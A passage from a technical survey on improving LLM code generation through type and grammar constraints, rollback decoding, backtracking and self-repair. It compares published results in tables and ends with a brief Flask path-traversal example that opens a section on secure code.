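Biagiola and colleagues used the same constrainer and six models, and found that type constraints lowered test scores. They tested each model on HumanEval at three temperatures, and the drop was statistically significant in 16 of the 18 settings. The table compares the percentage of HumanEval programs that passed in the two studies, using Biagiola and colleagues' results at temperature 0.1.

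| Model | Mündler and colleagues: unconstrained | Mündler and colleagues: with types | Biagiola and colleagues: unconstrained | Biagiola and colleagues: with types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 46.5 |
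| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 72.3 |

The studies disagree mainly because they applied the constraints to different programs. Mündler and colleagues wanted to estimate how a constrainer for all of TypeScript would perform, so they kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only the others with constraints. A program that doesn't compile always fails its tests, so replacing it can't lower the score. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the start, including those that would have been correct without constraints.

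The first design also leaves little room for improvement in a strong model. Only 17 of the 636 HumanEval programs from Qwen-2.5-32B failed to compile, so fixing all of them could have added at most 2.7 points. The constraints added 2.2 points, but these programs also got a second attempt, and the study did not measure how much a second attempt without constraints would have added.

A separate repair experiment comes closer to that comparison. Mündler and colleagues gave each model 292 programs that did not compile, along with the compiler's error messages. Qwen-2.5-32B correctly repaired 65% of the programs without constraints and 71% with constraints, while Gemma-2-2B repaired 12% and 21%. The stronger model fixed most of the programs from the error messages alone, but the weaker one gained proportionally much more from the constraints. The constrained figures again include a second attempt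 for any repair that did not compile.

### Valid programs that the constrainer blocks

To find out why the constraints did harm, Biagiola and colleagues ran the constrainer on 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler had accepted. The constrainer rejected 982, or 23%.

One of these programs counts even and odd palindromes. Its main function calls `isPalindrome`, which the model defines further down. TypeScript allows this *forward reference*, but the constrainer blocks the name because `isPalindrome` doesn't exist yet when it reads the call. Under constraints, the model had already written `is` and had to complete it as an existing name. It chose `isNaN`, which checks whether a value is not a number, and later wrote an unused helper called `isN`. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the same forced choice sent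 the model into a loop until it ran out of time or tokens. A TypeScript version of the `largest` program that calls `bigger` before defining it would have the same problem.

A constrainer is *sound* if every finished program it allows is valid, and *complete* if it allows every valid program. The type constrainer is meant to be sound but is not complete. A grammar for TypeScript would be complete but not sound, since it allows every valid program but also many with type errors. For a language with a rich type system, a constrainer can't be both, partly because it has to accept or reject unfinished text. For example, a program that so far ends in `isPalindrome(` may or may not define that function later.

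Biagiola and colleagues would put soundness first, because it guarantees that finished programs are valid. Cesario (2026), in *Language Models Need Some Space*, also argues for excluding all invalid programs, but warns that strict rules can damage functional correctness. Completeness seems more useful to an evaluator who can run a compiler, because the compiler will catch an invalid program that gets through, but no later check can recover a correct program that the constrainer kept the model from writing.

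Log probabilities also show the effect of blocking valid programs. At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less likely under the model than the unconstrained ones on 22% of tasks on average, and significantly more likely on only 2%. Outputs that timed out were the least likely. On tasks that Gemma-2-2B solved both with and without constraints, the likelihoods did not measurably differ.

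Training can make a model more likely to write programs that the constrainer accepts. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned two models with reinforcement learning, rewarding each accepted program. For Qwen-2.5-32B on HumanEval, the constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the unconstrained 82.0%. Part of this gain came from fewer constrainer crashes, so a more reliable constrainer might also have reduced the original loss. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores almost closed, but only because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The reward did not depend on whether the program worked, so the model could get it for well-typed code that was wrong. The training tasks also came from the same benchmarks as the final test, so the recovery may be smaller on new tasks. *GrammarRL* (2026) proposes a related remedy, which trains the model on outputs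 it generates under the grammar.

### A complete grammar and four small changes

TOML, a format for configuration files, is simple enough for a complete grammar. Biagiola and colleagues gave three models 100 tasks, ten times each, and counted the documents that matched the reference exactly. They then removed features from the grammar one at a time. Each reduced grammar could still express the same content.

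| Grammar | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Without comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Without dotted keys such as `a.b` | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| Without any optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Without a space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar raised the smallest model's score by 54% and the next smallest's by 2.5%. It did not change the score of the largest model, which almost never made a syntax error. The grammar was not sound, because it accepted documents that defined the same key twice, but it never lowered a score.

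Removing comments or dotted keys from the grammar had almost no effect, but forbidding the space before `=` reduced the number of correct documents from the largest model by 97%. Nearly all of its outputs then hit the limit of 60 seconds or 512 tokens. Tokenization may explain this. Many tokenizers join a space to the symbol after it, so the grammar may have banned the token that nearly always appeared in that position in the model's training data. Someone writing a grammar would probably consider the space unimportant and could easily omit it by accident.

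### How masking distorts the model's choices

Even a sound and complete constrainer changes how often the model writes each valid program. Suppose a database accepts only part of SQL, and the model starts its query with `WITH` with probability 0.9 and with `SELECT` with probability 0.1. The database supports only a few kinds of `WITH` query, so a query that starts with `WITH` has a 1% chance of being valid if the model continues without constraints. Every query that starts with `SELECT` would be valid.

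Both tokens can lead to a valid query, so the mask allows both, and the model picks `WITH` 90% of the time. The mask then has to push it into the 1% of continuations that the database supports. If the model instead wrote many queries freely and the evaluator kept only the valid ones, the share starting with `WITH` would be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1} = 0.083$$

The mask is therefore more than ten times as likely to produce a `WITH` query as the model's own distribution over valid queries. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general rule. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the text $s$, ends with something valid. After a prefix $s$, the correct probability of the next token $v$ is

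$$p(v \mid s, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid s)\,\frac{h(sv)}{h(s)}$$

A mask checks only whether a valid continuation exists, not how likely it is. The palindrome program went wrong because the constrainer allowed `is` as the start of `isNaN`, although the model was heading for `isPalindrome`. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends this analysis to speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which one model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them.

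Rejection sampling, which generates freely and discards invalid outputs, gives the correct distribution. In the SQL example, 10.9% of free outputs are valid, so rejection sampling needs about nine attempts per query. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of attempts has no upper limit and could become enormous for a strict grammar. The paper proposes Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts with a valid output and repeatedly revises it. Another method, ASAp, records which prefixes led to dead ends and makes them less likely in later samples.

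These corrections are slow. Özgü and colleagues compared ASAp with masking on small grammars for logic formulas, using Mistral-7B. Masking took 3.0 seconds per output and ASAp took 16.6. On four SQL tasks, masking averaged 3.9 seconds and ASAp 80, and with one full SQL grammar ASAp needed 84 minutes for a single output. Their own method, SHIM, estimates $h$ with a small statistical model trained on 1,000 unconstrained outputs labelled as valid or invalid. It adds the logarithm of the estimate to each allowed token's logit. On the logic grammars, SHIM's output distribution was on average four to five times closer to the correct one than masking's, measured by KL divergence, and its faster version took 2.5 seconds per output.

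But Özgü and colleagues did not measure whether the outputs solved their tasks. Matching the model's distribution helps only if the valid outputs with high probability under the model are also good ones. AdapTrack corrects the distortion by backtracking, which the next section covers.

### Constraints from an API specification

Constraints can help more when they include information the model lacks. A program that uses a web service such as Slack must send its request to an exact address, with parameters the service recognizes. Models often generate addresses and parameters that don't exist. In *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025), no open-weight model solved more than 40% of the 395 tasks in WAPIIBench, a benchmark for writing such requests in JavaScript.

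Most web services publish a machine-readable description of their addresses and parameters in a format called OpenAPI. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that turns these descriptions into constraints. For instance, once the model has written `axios.post(`, the constraints allow only addresses that accept POST requests. After the address, the model can write only the parameters defined for it, and cannot close the list until it has included all the required ones.

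The constraints eliminated invented addresses and parameters. The average share of correct requests rose from 13% to 28% when the model had to choose the address itself, and from 26% to 57% when the prompt supplied it. These averages exclude models that wrote no working code in a given setting. With the address supplied, CodeLlama-70B reached 72% with constraints, while GPT-4o, whose API does not allow these constraints, reached 59% without them.

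Adding the same documentation to the prompt was less reliable. It raised the first average to 22% but did not help when the prompt already supplied the address, because many models then added parameters that the task did not need. Using both methods gave the best single result for complete requests, 67% with DeepSeek-Coder-33B, but some models did worse with both than with neither.

This constrainer is also incomplete, because it allows only one of the ways of writing a request that the JavaScript library accepts. This may be why, when the model chose the address, 81% of programs ran without errors, compared with 92% without constraints. Even so, the information in the specification helped more than the restriction hurt. The gains were smaller and less consistent on 28 tasks from real software projects, where constraints lowered the scores of 6 of the 23 models when they had to choose the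 address. The prototype also cut generation speed by 67% to 76%, though a faster engine should avoid most of that slowdown.

### Leaving room to reason

It is not clear whether constraints make a model reason worse. The experiments by Mündler and colleagues, Biagiola and colleagues, and Maninger and colleagues don't show whether they do, because the models were asked to write code without a separate reasoning stage. A constraint could prevent reasoning if it applied from the first token. If a grammar requires the output to start with `def`, for example, a reasoning model can't work out that a list may contain only negative numbers before it starts writing the code.

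Current engines avoid this by constraining only part of the output. An example grammar for LLGuidance accepts any text up to the marker that closes the reasoning, then requires JSON. XGrammar-2 leaves the output unconstrained until the model produces a chosen tag, applies the grammar for that tag, and then lifts the constraint. An evaluator could use either to constrain only the program and leave the reasoning and explanation free.

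This may still cause trouble if the model has planned a program that the grammar doesn't allow. To measure the effect, an evaluator can save the reasoning from each task and generate the answer from it twice, once with the grammar and once without. Any difference in the scores comes from constraining the answer. A third run with the grammar applied from the first token would show how much the score drops when the model can't reason at all.

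### When to constrain and what to log

Constraints are most promising when the language is small and has a complete grammar, when the model is weak, or when the model is unlikely to know the specification. For a strong model writing TypeScript, it is safer to generate freely and use constraints only if the program doesn't compile. An equal-budget comparison should include a third method that sends the error message back to the model, since this may work just as well.

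Before using a constrainer, an evaluator should run known valid programs through it. These should include reference solutions and, more importantly, compiled programs that the model wrote without constraints, because they reflect the model's usual style. The check needs no GPU once the programs exist. If the constrainer rejects 23% of them, as the one for TypeScript did, it will probably do more harm than good. The rejected programs also show what to fix in the constrainer, such as how it handles a missing space or a forward reference.

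For each program, the log should contain the engine version, the exact grammar, the checking time and the reason generation stopped. It should also list each position where the constrainer blocked the model's most probable token, with that token and its replacement. This makes it easy to trace a wrong answer that begins with `isNaN` instead of `isPalindrome`.

If the engine computes full masks, the most useful number to record is $Z$, the share of probability that the mask left at each step. A value near 1 means that the constrainer hardly intervened, while 0.02 means that it blocked 98% of what the model might have written. The product of these values over a program of $n$ tokens links its probability without constraints, $P$, to its probability under masking, $Q$:

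$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = Q(y_1, \dots, y_n)\prod_{t=1}^{n} Z_t$$

Weighting each output by this product can correct average scores for the distortion. In the SQL example, the weight is 1 for every `SELECT` query and averages 0.01 for `WITH` queries, which brings the share of `WITH` back from 90% to about 8%. The calculation assumes sampling at temperature 1 without top-k or top-p, and it gives unfinished programs a weight of zero. For long programs, a few outputs may have nearly all the weight, so the corrected average can be very noisy even with hundreds of samples.

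## Rolling back to an earlier point and regenerating

With rollback, the decoder deletes the program back to an earlier point and generates again from there. This can remove a token that turns out to be a mistake ten steps later, whereas a mask can only block the next token. The hard parts are detecting the mistake early, deciding how far to go back, and keeping the model from writing the same thing again.

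### The loop on a short function

Jiang and colleagues introduced this method for code in 2024 with ROCODE, and Wu and colleagues used nearly the same loop in 2026. Suppose the prompt for `largest` includes one visible test, which checks that `largest([-3, -1])` returns -1.

1. The model generates one line, `best = 0`, and the decoder pauses at the line break.
2. The decoder copies the unfinished program and patches the copy so that it can run, for instance by giving an empty `for` block a body.
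3. It parses the copy, runs it on the visible test's input and looks for repeated statements, because small models sometimes write one `elif` after another until they run out of tokens.
4. If a check fails, the decoder looks for a place to return to. A syntax error has a position and a crash has a line number. If there is no usable position, or the same place keeps failing, the decoder picks the line where the model was most uncertain.
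5. It deletes everything from that place on, lowers the probability of the branch that failed, and lets the model continue.

In the example, the first four lines pass every check because nothing crashes. The mistake shows only after `return best`, when the function returns 0. The failed comparison is in the test, not in the function, so it doesn't identify a line to go back to. The decoder therefore finds the point of highest entropy, 1.09 after `best =`, and goes back to the start of that line. That was the first line the model wrote, so the decoder deletes the whole answer. Rollback saves tokens only if the mistake comes late, and many benchmark functions are only a few lines long.

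The checks can also flag correct code. Suppose a correct version of `largest` calls a helper function, `bigger`, that is defined later in the program. If the decoder runs `largest` before the model has written `bigger`, the code will crash. The decoder would then delete correct code and make the model less likely to generate it again. In the study by Wu and colleagues, undefined names were among the most frequent causes of rollback, and some may have been helpers the model had not yet written.

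### Penalising the failed branch

Jiang and colleagues lower the probability of every token on the failed path. If $r$ is the return point and $t$ the position of a token on that path, they multiply the token's probability by

$$\lambda^{\,t-r}, \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Tokens near the return point keep most of their weight, and tokens near the error lose more. In `best = 0`, the token `0` is two places after the start of the line, so one failure reduces its weight to 81% and a second to 66%. At that point `nums` overtakes it. The penalties apply only while the model follows the failed path, so they do not affect what it writes after `nums`.

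Blocking a token completely would be simpler than penalizing it, but could exclude a harmless token. When Jiang and colleagues disabled only the most uncertain token instead of using their usual rollback rule, the share of HumanEval programs that passed fell from 57.3% to 47.5%. They also tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.99, and the pass rate declined slightly as the penalty became milder.

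Wu and colleagues penalise only the first token of the failed branch. If the decoder has gone back to the start of the line, that token is `best`, not `0`. With greedy decoding, the model will write `best = 0` again until another first token becomes more likely than `best`. If `best` has a probability of 0.60 and the next most likely token 0.20, this takes eleven failures. Going back only to the position just after `best =` would take four, but that requires a way to identify the number as the fault.

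### What ROCODE achieved

Jiang and colleagues tested ROCODE mainly on CodeLlama-7B and averaged the results of three runs. On HumanEval, ROCODE could generate up to 1,024 tokens per task, including deleted ones, and the filtering and repair methods had the same limit. The table gives each method's result with its best sampling settings.

| Method | Passed | Tokens used | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
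| Ordinary decoding | 31.1% | 446 | 0.31 |
| Several samples, filtered by visible tests | 36.0% | 532 | 0.33 |
| Repair by prompting | 32.5% | 623 | 0.50 |
| PG-TD, a tree search guided by tests | 46.3% | 675 | 1.22 |
| ROCODE | 57.3% | 503 | 0.62 |

ROCODE used fewer tokens than repair but took longer, because it runs a check after every line. An evaluator who counts only tokens would miss the extra time.

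The choice of return point explains a fairly small part of the gain. A variant that kept the line-by-line checks and the penalties but always went back to the beginning passed 50.6% of the tasks. Always going back to the reported error gave 51.2%, and always going back to the most uncertain line gave 49.4%. The full method, which combines these last two rules, passed 57.3%, or about 11 more problems than restarting from the beginning. An evaluator could therefore get much of the benefit from a simpler program that stops a bad attempt early and restarts with a penalty.

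The gain also depends on the tests. With greedy decoding, ROCODE added 22.7 points on HumanEval, where the prompt contains examples with expected outputs, but only 5.0 points on MBPP, where Jiang and colleagues gave it one test input and no expected output. Without an expected output, the decoder can detect a crash but not that `largest` returns the wrong number. The benchmarks differ in other ways too.

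ROCODE's improvement on 90 competition problems from the CodeForces website looks too good. CodeLlama-34B solved none of them with ordinary decoding and up to 8.9% with ROCODE. Only about 6% of the programs from ordinary decoding compiled, which is strangely low for a model of that size writing Python. Wu and colleagues report that the same model solved 11% of the same set with simple restarts. Something other than poor programming, such as the output format or the length limit, probably lowered the baseline score.

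### Eight ways to measure doubt

Wu and colleagues changed only the loop's measure of uncertainty. They tested CodeLlama-34B and six models with about 7 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek, StarCoder2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and SafeCoder. Each task had a budget of 1,536 tokens, of which one program could use at most 768. The decoder used the uncertainty measure only when the error had no usable position or the same position had failed more than twice in a row.

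The table gives the measures at two positions in `largest`, assuming the model wrote `0` after `best =` and `in` after `for n`. The last column shows how the study combined the values for a whole line.

| Measure | Value for one token | After `best =` | After `for n` | Whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | $-\log p$ of the token written | 0.67 | 0.01 | Mean |
| Entropy | Spread over all candidates | 1.09 | 0.06 | Maximum |
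| Maximum probability | 1 minus the top probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | Maximum |
| Least confidence | 1 minus the top probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | Mean |
| Margin | 1 minus the gap between the top two | 0.83 | 0.02 | Mean |
| Gini impurity | $1 - \sum p^2$ | 0.61 | 0.02 | Mean |
| Predictive entropy | Entropy of the average of five passes | n/a | n/a | Mean |
| Variation ratio | Share of five passes that disagree with the commonest token | n/a | n/a | Mean |

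The last two need five extra passes through the model with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network each time. The other six come from probabilities the model has already computed.

No measure was best in every case. With CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval, the pass rate ranged from 36% for predictive entropy to 44% for the margin, with entropy at 39%. With Qwen2.5-7B, entropy and Gini impurity tied for first at 55%, while the margin gave 49%. Each figure comes from a single run, so these differences are weak evidence for preferring one measure. The two measures that need the most compute were not generally better, so entropy or negative log-likelihood is a sensible default.

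Entropy may be least helpful for the mistakes that matter most. It averaged 1.85 at rollbacks caused by syntax errors, which a parser finds anyway, but 0.94 for undefined names and 0.70 for invalid values. When the model makes a logic mistake with high confidence, entropy is low at that point, so the decoder may go back to the wrong line.

Two diagnostic figures in the study are less impressive than they sound. On HumanEval, when entropy chose the return point and the error had a line number, the return point was within three lines of that line 86% of the time, but a random line in a six-line function is often that close. The next check passed after 78% of the entropy-guided rollbacks, but that check covers only one new line, and many wrong programs pass every check until their last line.

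In one successful repair, the model had stored an average in `mean` and then called `mean(numbers)` as if it were a function. After a rollback, it wrote `x - mean` instead. In another, it had begun to write a separate `if` for each possible input string of brackets. The repetition check detected this, and the model replaced these with a general loop.

### What each part contributed

The ablation, in which Wu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, used only CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval.

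| Version | Pass rate | Problems solved, of 164 | Compile rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.23 | 38 | 0.84 |
| Error checks without rollback | 0.25 | 41 | 0.86 |
| Rollback guided by uncertainty alone | 0.27 | 44 | 0.88 |
| Rollback guided by errors | 0.33 | 54 | 0.92 |
| Full method without the penalty | 0.37 | 61 | 0.94 |
| Full method | 0.39 | 64 | 0.96 |

Rollback guided by error messages solved 16 more problems than ordinary decoding, and using uncertainty solved another 10. The penalty accounts for only three of these 26. This is puzzling because the study's default temperature is 0, and greedy decoding should write the same text again after a rollback unless something lowers its probability. Rounding or a cut in the middle of a token could change a few tokens, but these seem unlikely to explain the other 23 problems. The paper mentions elsewhere that the restart baseline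 lacks "sequence blocking", which may be an undescribed part of the method and would explain the result.

### Thirty-eight, 53 and 68 problems

In the study's main comparison, rollback beat restarts by 13 to 20 points on HumanEval for all seven models. Those runs used temperature 0, where a restart only repeats the first attempt. Wu and colleagues ran a second comparison at temperature 0.2, with CodeLlama-7B and the same budget of 1,536 tokens.

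| | Restart | Rollback to the error line | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval problems solved, of 164 | 38 | 53 | 68 |
| Tokens per task | 1,224 | 935 | 644 |
| Rollbacks per task | none | 72 | 13 |
| CodeForces problems solved, of 90 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tokens per task | 1,427 | 1,399 | 1,305 |
| Rollbacks per task | none | 97 | 51 |

Here a restart can produce a different program. All three methods could stop when the visible tests passed. The full method solved the most problems and used the fewest tokens, so its lead cannot come from a larger budget. The simpler method rolled back 72 times per task because it keeps returning to the line that crashed, although the cause is often further up.

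The advantage over restarts on HumanEval is too large to attribute to chance in this one run. Even if the two methods had solved entirely different problems, chance would produce a split as uneven as 38 to 68 less than 1% of the time. The contribution of uncertainty is less clear because the paper does not report how many problems both the full method and error-line rollback solved. If the full method solved the same 53 problems as error-line rollback and 15 more, the difference is clear, but if the two sets barely overlap, chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in five. The CodeForces result, four problems against two, is no evidence either way.

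The restart baseline was still weak. It solved 38 problems, no more than greedy decoding. It sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which gives little variety between attempts. Each attempt could use up to 768 tokens, so one that ran to the limit left enough of the token budget for only one more. Guo and colleagues found that CodeLlama-7B often runs to the limit. A better stop rule and a higher temperature might have given restarts many more useful attempts from the same budget.

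The results also depend heavily on the set-up. With greedy decoding, CodeLlama-7B solved about 51 HumanEval problems in Jiang and colleagues' tests and 38 in Wu and colleagues' tests. Rollback raised the totals to 88 and 64. The baselines differ by 13 problems, nearly as many as the 15 that error-line rollback added in the comparison at temperature 0.2.

Newer models leave less room for improvement on these tasks. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B solved 87.8% of HumanEval on the first attempt, leaving 20 problems unsolved. Rollback could still help such a model on harder problems, but the CodeForces results do not show that it does, since even the full method solved only 4 of 90 problems there.

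### Backtracking out of a constrainer's dead end

Rollback can also correct the distortion that masking causes. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who uses PyTorch 2.0 and needs the rank of a matrix. The model's most likely output is `torch.matrix_rank`, at 57%, but version 2.0 no longer has that function. The second most likely, `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`, is correct and has a probability of 19%. The function `torch.matrix_power` also exists, but it does something else and has a probability of only 0.2%.

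A mask allows the token `matrix` because `matrix_power` begins with it, and the model chooses it with a probability of 60.46%. After `matrix_`, the model gives `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the constrainer blocks it, so the model has to choose one of the few remaining options, usually `power`. Masking thus produces `matrix_power` 58% of the time, almost 300 times as often as the model would without the mask.

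AdapTrack treats the blocked token as news about the earlier choice. Almost everything the model wanted to write after `matrix` is invalid, so the probability of choosing `matrix` in the first place should have been about 0.55%. The decoder has already chosen it with probability $p = 0.6046$ and wants the final probability to be $p' = 0.0055$. It therefore keeps the token with probability $p'/p$, about 0.009, because

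$$p \times \frac{p'}{p} = p'$$

In the other 99% of cases, it goes back and draws a different first token, most likely the one that leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`. If the constrainer had blocked only an unlikely continuation, $p'$ would be close to $p$ and the decoder would nearly always carry on.

AdapTrack estimates how much of the probability after each prefix leads to valid code. It starts by assuming every unexplored continuation is valid, and lowers the estimate whenever the constrainer rejects one. The output then has the correct relative probabilities among the sequences it has explored. ASAp, the method from the previous section that remembers dead ends, uses the same kind of estimate but applies it only to later samples, while AdapTrack also corrects the sample in progress.

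To test this, Li and colleagues collected 419 functions from the first version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. Version 2 still supports these functions, but only under longer names that start with `compat.v1`. The constrainer had information about which version was in use, but the prompts did not include it. The researchers also took 1,000 files from GitHub that use such functions. The table shows how often greedy decoding with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave the exact name or, in the last two rows, a TypeScript program that passed its tests.

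| Task | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function names, version 2 | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| Names in real files | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval in TypeScript | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP in TypeScript | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

For the version 2 names, AdapTrack called the model about 60% more often than masking, averaged over four models. The extra calls seem worthwhile, because when Li and colleagues drew ten masked samples and counted a success if any was right, the rate was 50.3%, below AdapTrack's rate with a single answer. Most corrections were short, and a limit of two to eight tokens on each backward step kept most of the benefit.

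The gain on whole programs is smaller, and backtracking cannot make up for a constrainer that rejects valid code. The TypeScript tests used the type constrainer of Mündler and colleagues, with some bugs fixed. With StarCoder2-7B on MBPP, masking lowered the pass rate from 56.7% to 52.1%. AdapTrack raised it to 54.4%, recovering about half of the loss.

### Searching several prefixes at once

ROCODE and AdapTrack develop one program at a time. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) presents a framework that can keep several unfinished programs and choose which to extend at each step. For example, one prefix might contain `best = 0` and another `best = nums[0]`. If the first fails a test, the decoder can extend the second instead of going back.

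The framework stores prefixes as a tree and can search it in several ways. *Beam search* keeps the few most probable prefixes at each step. *Sequential Monte Carlo* keeps a fixed number of samples and replaces those that break a rule with copies of the others. *Monte Carlo tree search* finishes a program, checks it, and uses the result to decide which earlier choices to try again. *Best-first search*, which is close to ROCODE, follows the most probable prefix. After a failed check, it returns to the start of the line and lowers the score of the failed path.

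With CodeLlama-7B on MBPP and five programs at a time, the type of check mattered more than the type of search. Sampling without checks solved 32.3% of the tasks. A syntax check raised this to 34.0%, and unit tests raised it to 60.0%. Combining both checks with a ban on comments gave 60.7%. With the same checks, the best search method, ASAp, reached 68.9%, but it took 84 seconds per task, compared with 3.2 for sampling. When Princis and colleagues searched for the best settings with a soft limit of 10 seconds, ASAp and Monte Carlo tree search scored about the same as plain sampling, and the simpler methods did better.

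These scores are somewhat inflated for every method that used tests, because the visible tests that guided the search also counted, together with the hidden ones, towards the final score. The baseline is also unstable. CodeLlama-7B without constraints scored 49.6% in one experiment and 36.1% in another on the same test problems.

The framework also handled Rust, a language with strict rules about types and memory. To check an unfinished function, the framework closes the open brackets and appends `todo!()`, which the compiler accepts in place of a missing result. Best-first search with these checks raised the compile rate from 63.8% to 88.3%. Each check took about a second, so the average time rose from 4.7 to 21.4 seconds. Princis and colleagues do not report how many of the Rust programs passed their tests.

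Searching several prefixes takes memory as well as time. Each prefix needs its own cache of intermediate results, up to half a gigabyte in these experiments, so the framework deletes the caches of prefixes it is not about to extend. If the search later returns to one of those prefixes, the model has to process it again.

### Rollback or a request for repair

Any API allows a simpler kind of correction, in which the user sends the finished program back with the error message and asks for a new version. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this method, tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The gains were often modest and sometimes absent once the extra computation for repairs was counted. Feedback from a stronger model helped considerably, which suggests that the models could often fix faults that they could not find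 themselves.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the value of feedback from the value of another attempt. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models first tried 378 MBPP tasks with greedy decoding, then retried each failed task up to eight times at temperature 0.8. Depending on the condition, the retry prompt added nothing, the failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the failed program with the test output, or the program and test output with a request to explain the failure first.

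| Added to the retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an explanation first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Fresh attempts did best with the two smaller models, tied with repair on the 7-billion-parameter model, and always used the fewest tokens. The test output made no significant difference. A model that saw its failed program wrote an almost identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. Verma calls this *anchoring*. Anchoring did more harm when the first attempts were worse, and it also appeared in two DeepSeek-Coder models.

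Rollback might beat repair because it deletes the faulty line, whereas a repair prompt shows the model that line and may anchor it to the mistake. But rollback keeps everything before the cut, so if the real mistake is earlier, the model builds on it again. Rollback also gives the model no explanation of what went wrong. *Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation* (2025) describes a related method that uses the results of running unfinished code to guide the model as it writes the next lines.

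Stronger models seem to make better use of error messages. Arimbur compared up to four rounds of repair with five independent samples on HumanEval.

| Model | Solved by repair | Tokens | Solved by five samples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
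| Qwen3-32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

The token counts are biased against sampling, however, because repair stopped at the first success while sampling always produced all five programs. For Llama 3.3 70B, one round of samples took about 46,000 tokens. If 83% of first samples passed, the same rate as with greedy decoding, stopping at the first success would have used roughly 63,000 to 78,000 tokens, fewer than repair used. The error messages also came from the tests used for scoring, which a user would not normally have. The lead of four problems for the 70B model is too small to show which method is better.

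All direct comparisons of repair with control of decoding use CodeLlama. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, ROCODE passed 57.3% of HumanEval and repair passed 32.5% with the same token limit. In Princis and colleagues' tests on MBPP, repair passed 47.5%, sampling again until the checks passed reached 57.6%, and checking five programs in parallel reached 60.7%. The parallel method was the fastest but processed about twice as many tokens as repeated sampling. These results are good evidence for rollback over repair when a weak model tends to stick to its first attempt. Nobody has published a comparison at equal compute for a current model that can use error messages.

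### What the loop needs from an interface

The basic loop needs less access than the full method. To go back to an error line, the evaluator must be able to stop generation at a line break and send an edited prefix for the model to continue exactly where it ends. Sampling at a moderate temperature can then vary the output, so the loop doesn't need a penalty. Some hosts of open-weight models accept raw text for completion, so they can run this version. Each rollback is a new request, so its price depends on whether the host reuses its cache for the unchanged part of the prefix.

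Applying the penalty requires control over the probability of one token at one position. If the host accepts a logit bias, the evaluator can request a single token with the bias and then continue without it, which is slow but workable. Choosing the return point by uncertainty requires logprobs for every generated token. Calculating exact entropy requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary, although the top few candidates give a fair approximation when they hold nearly all the probability. AdapTrack requires the full distribution at each step, which in practice means running the model oneself.

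A chat API without prefill does not meet the first requirement. If the evaluator instead pastes the retained lines into a new message, the probabilities at the rollback point change because the lines are now part of a request. Any penalty or entropy value from the old prefix no longer applies.

With OpenAI's custom tools, the evaluator could put the retained lines into a regular expression, but doing this in a loop would be expensive. After every rollback, the customer would pay for the model to generate those lines again, and a reasoning model would first plan the whole program again.

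## Steering generation toward secure code

A program can pass every test and still let an attacker do something its author never intended. The function below uses Flask, a Python library for building websites, to send users files from a folder called `uploads`.

```python
@app.route("/download")
def download():
    name = request.args["file"]
    return send_file(os.path.join("uploads", name))
```

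A test that asks for `report.pdf` gets the right file, so the function passes. But an attacker can ask for `../config.py`. The two dots lead out of the folder, and the function returns a settings file that may contain passwords. Security engineers call this flaw *path traversal*. A new last line fixes it:

```python
    return send_from_directory("uploads", name)
```

Flask's `send_from_directory` rejects any path that leads out of the folder. Both versions are valid Python and both pass the test, so neither a grammar nor a type checker would favour the safe one.

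### Counting programs that are both correct and secure

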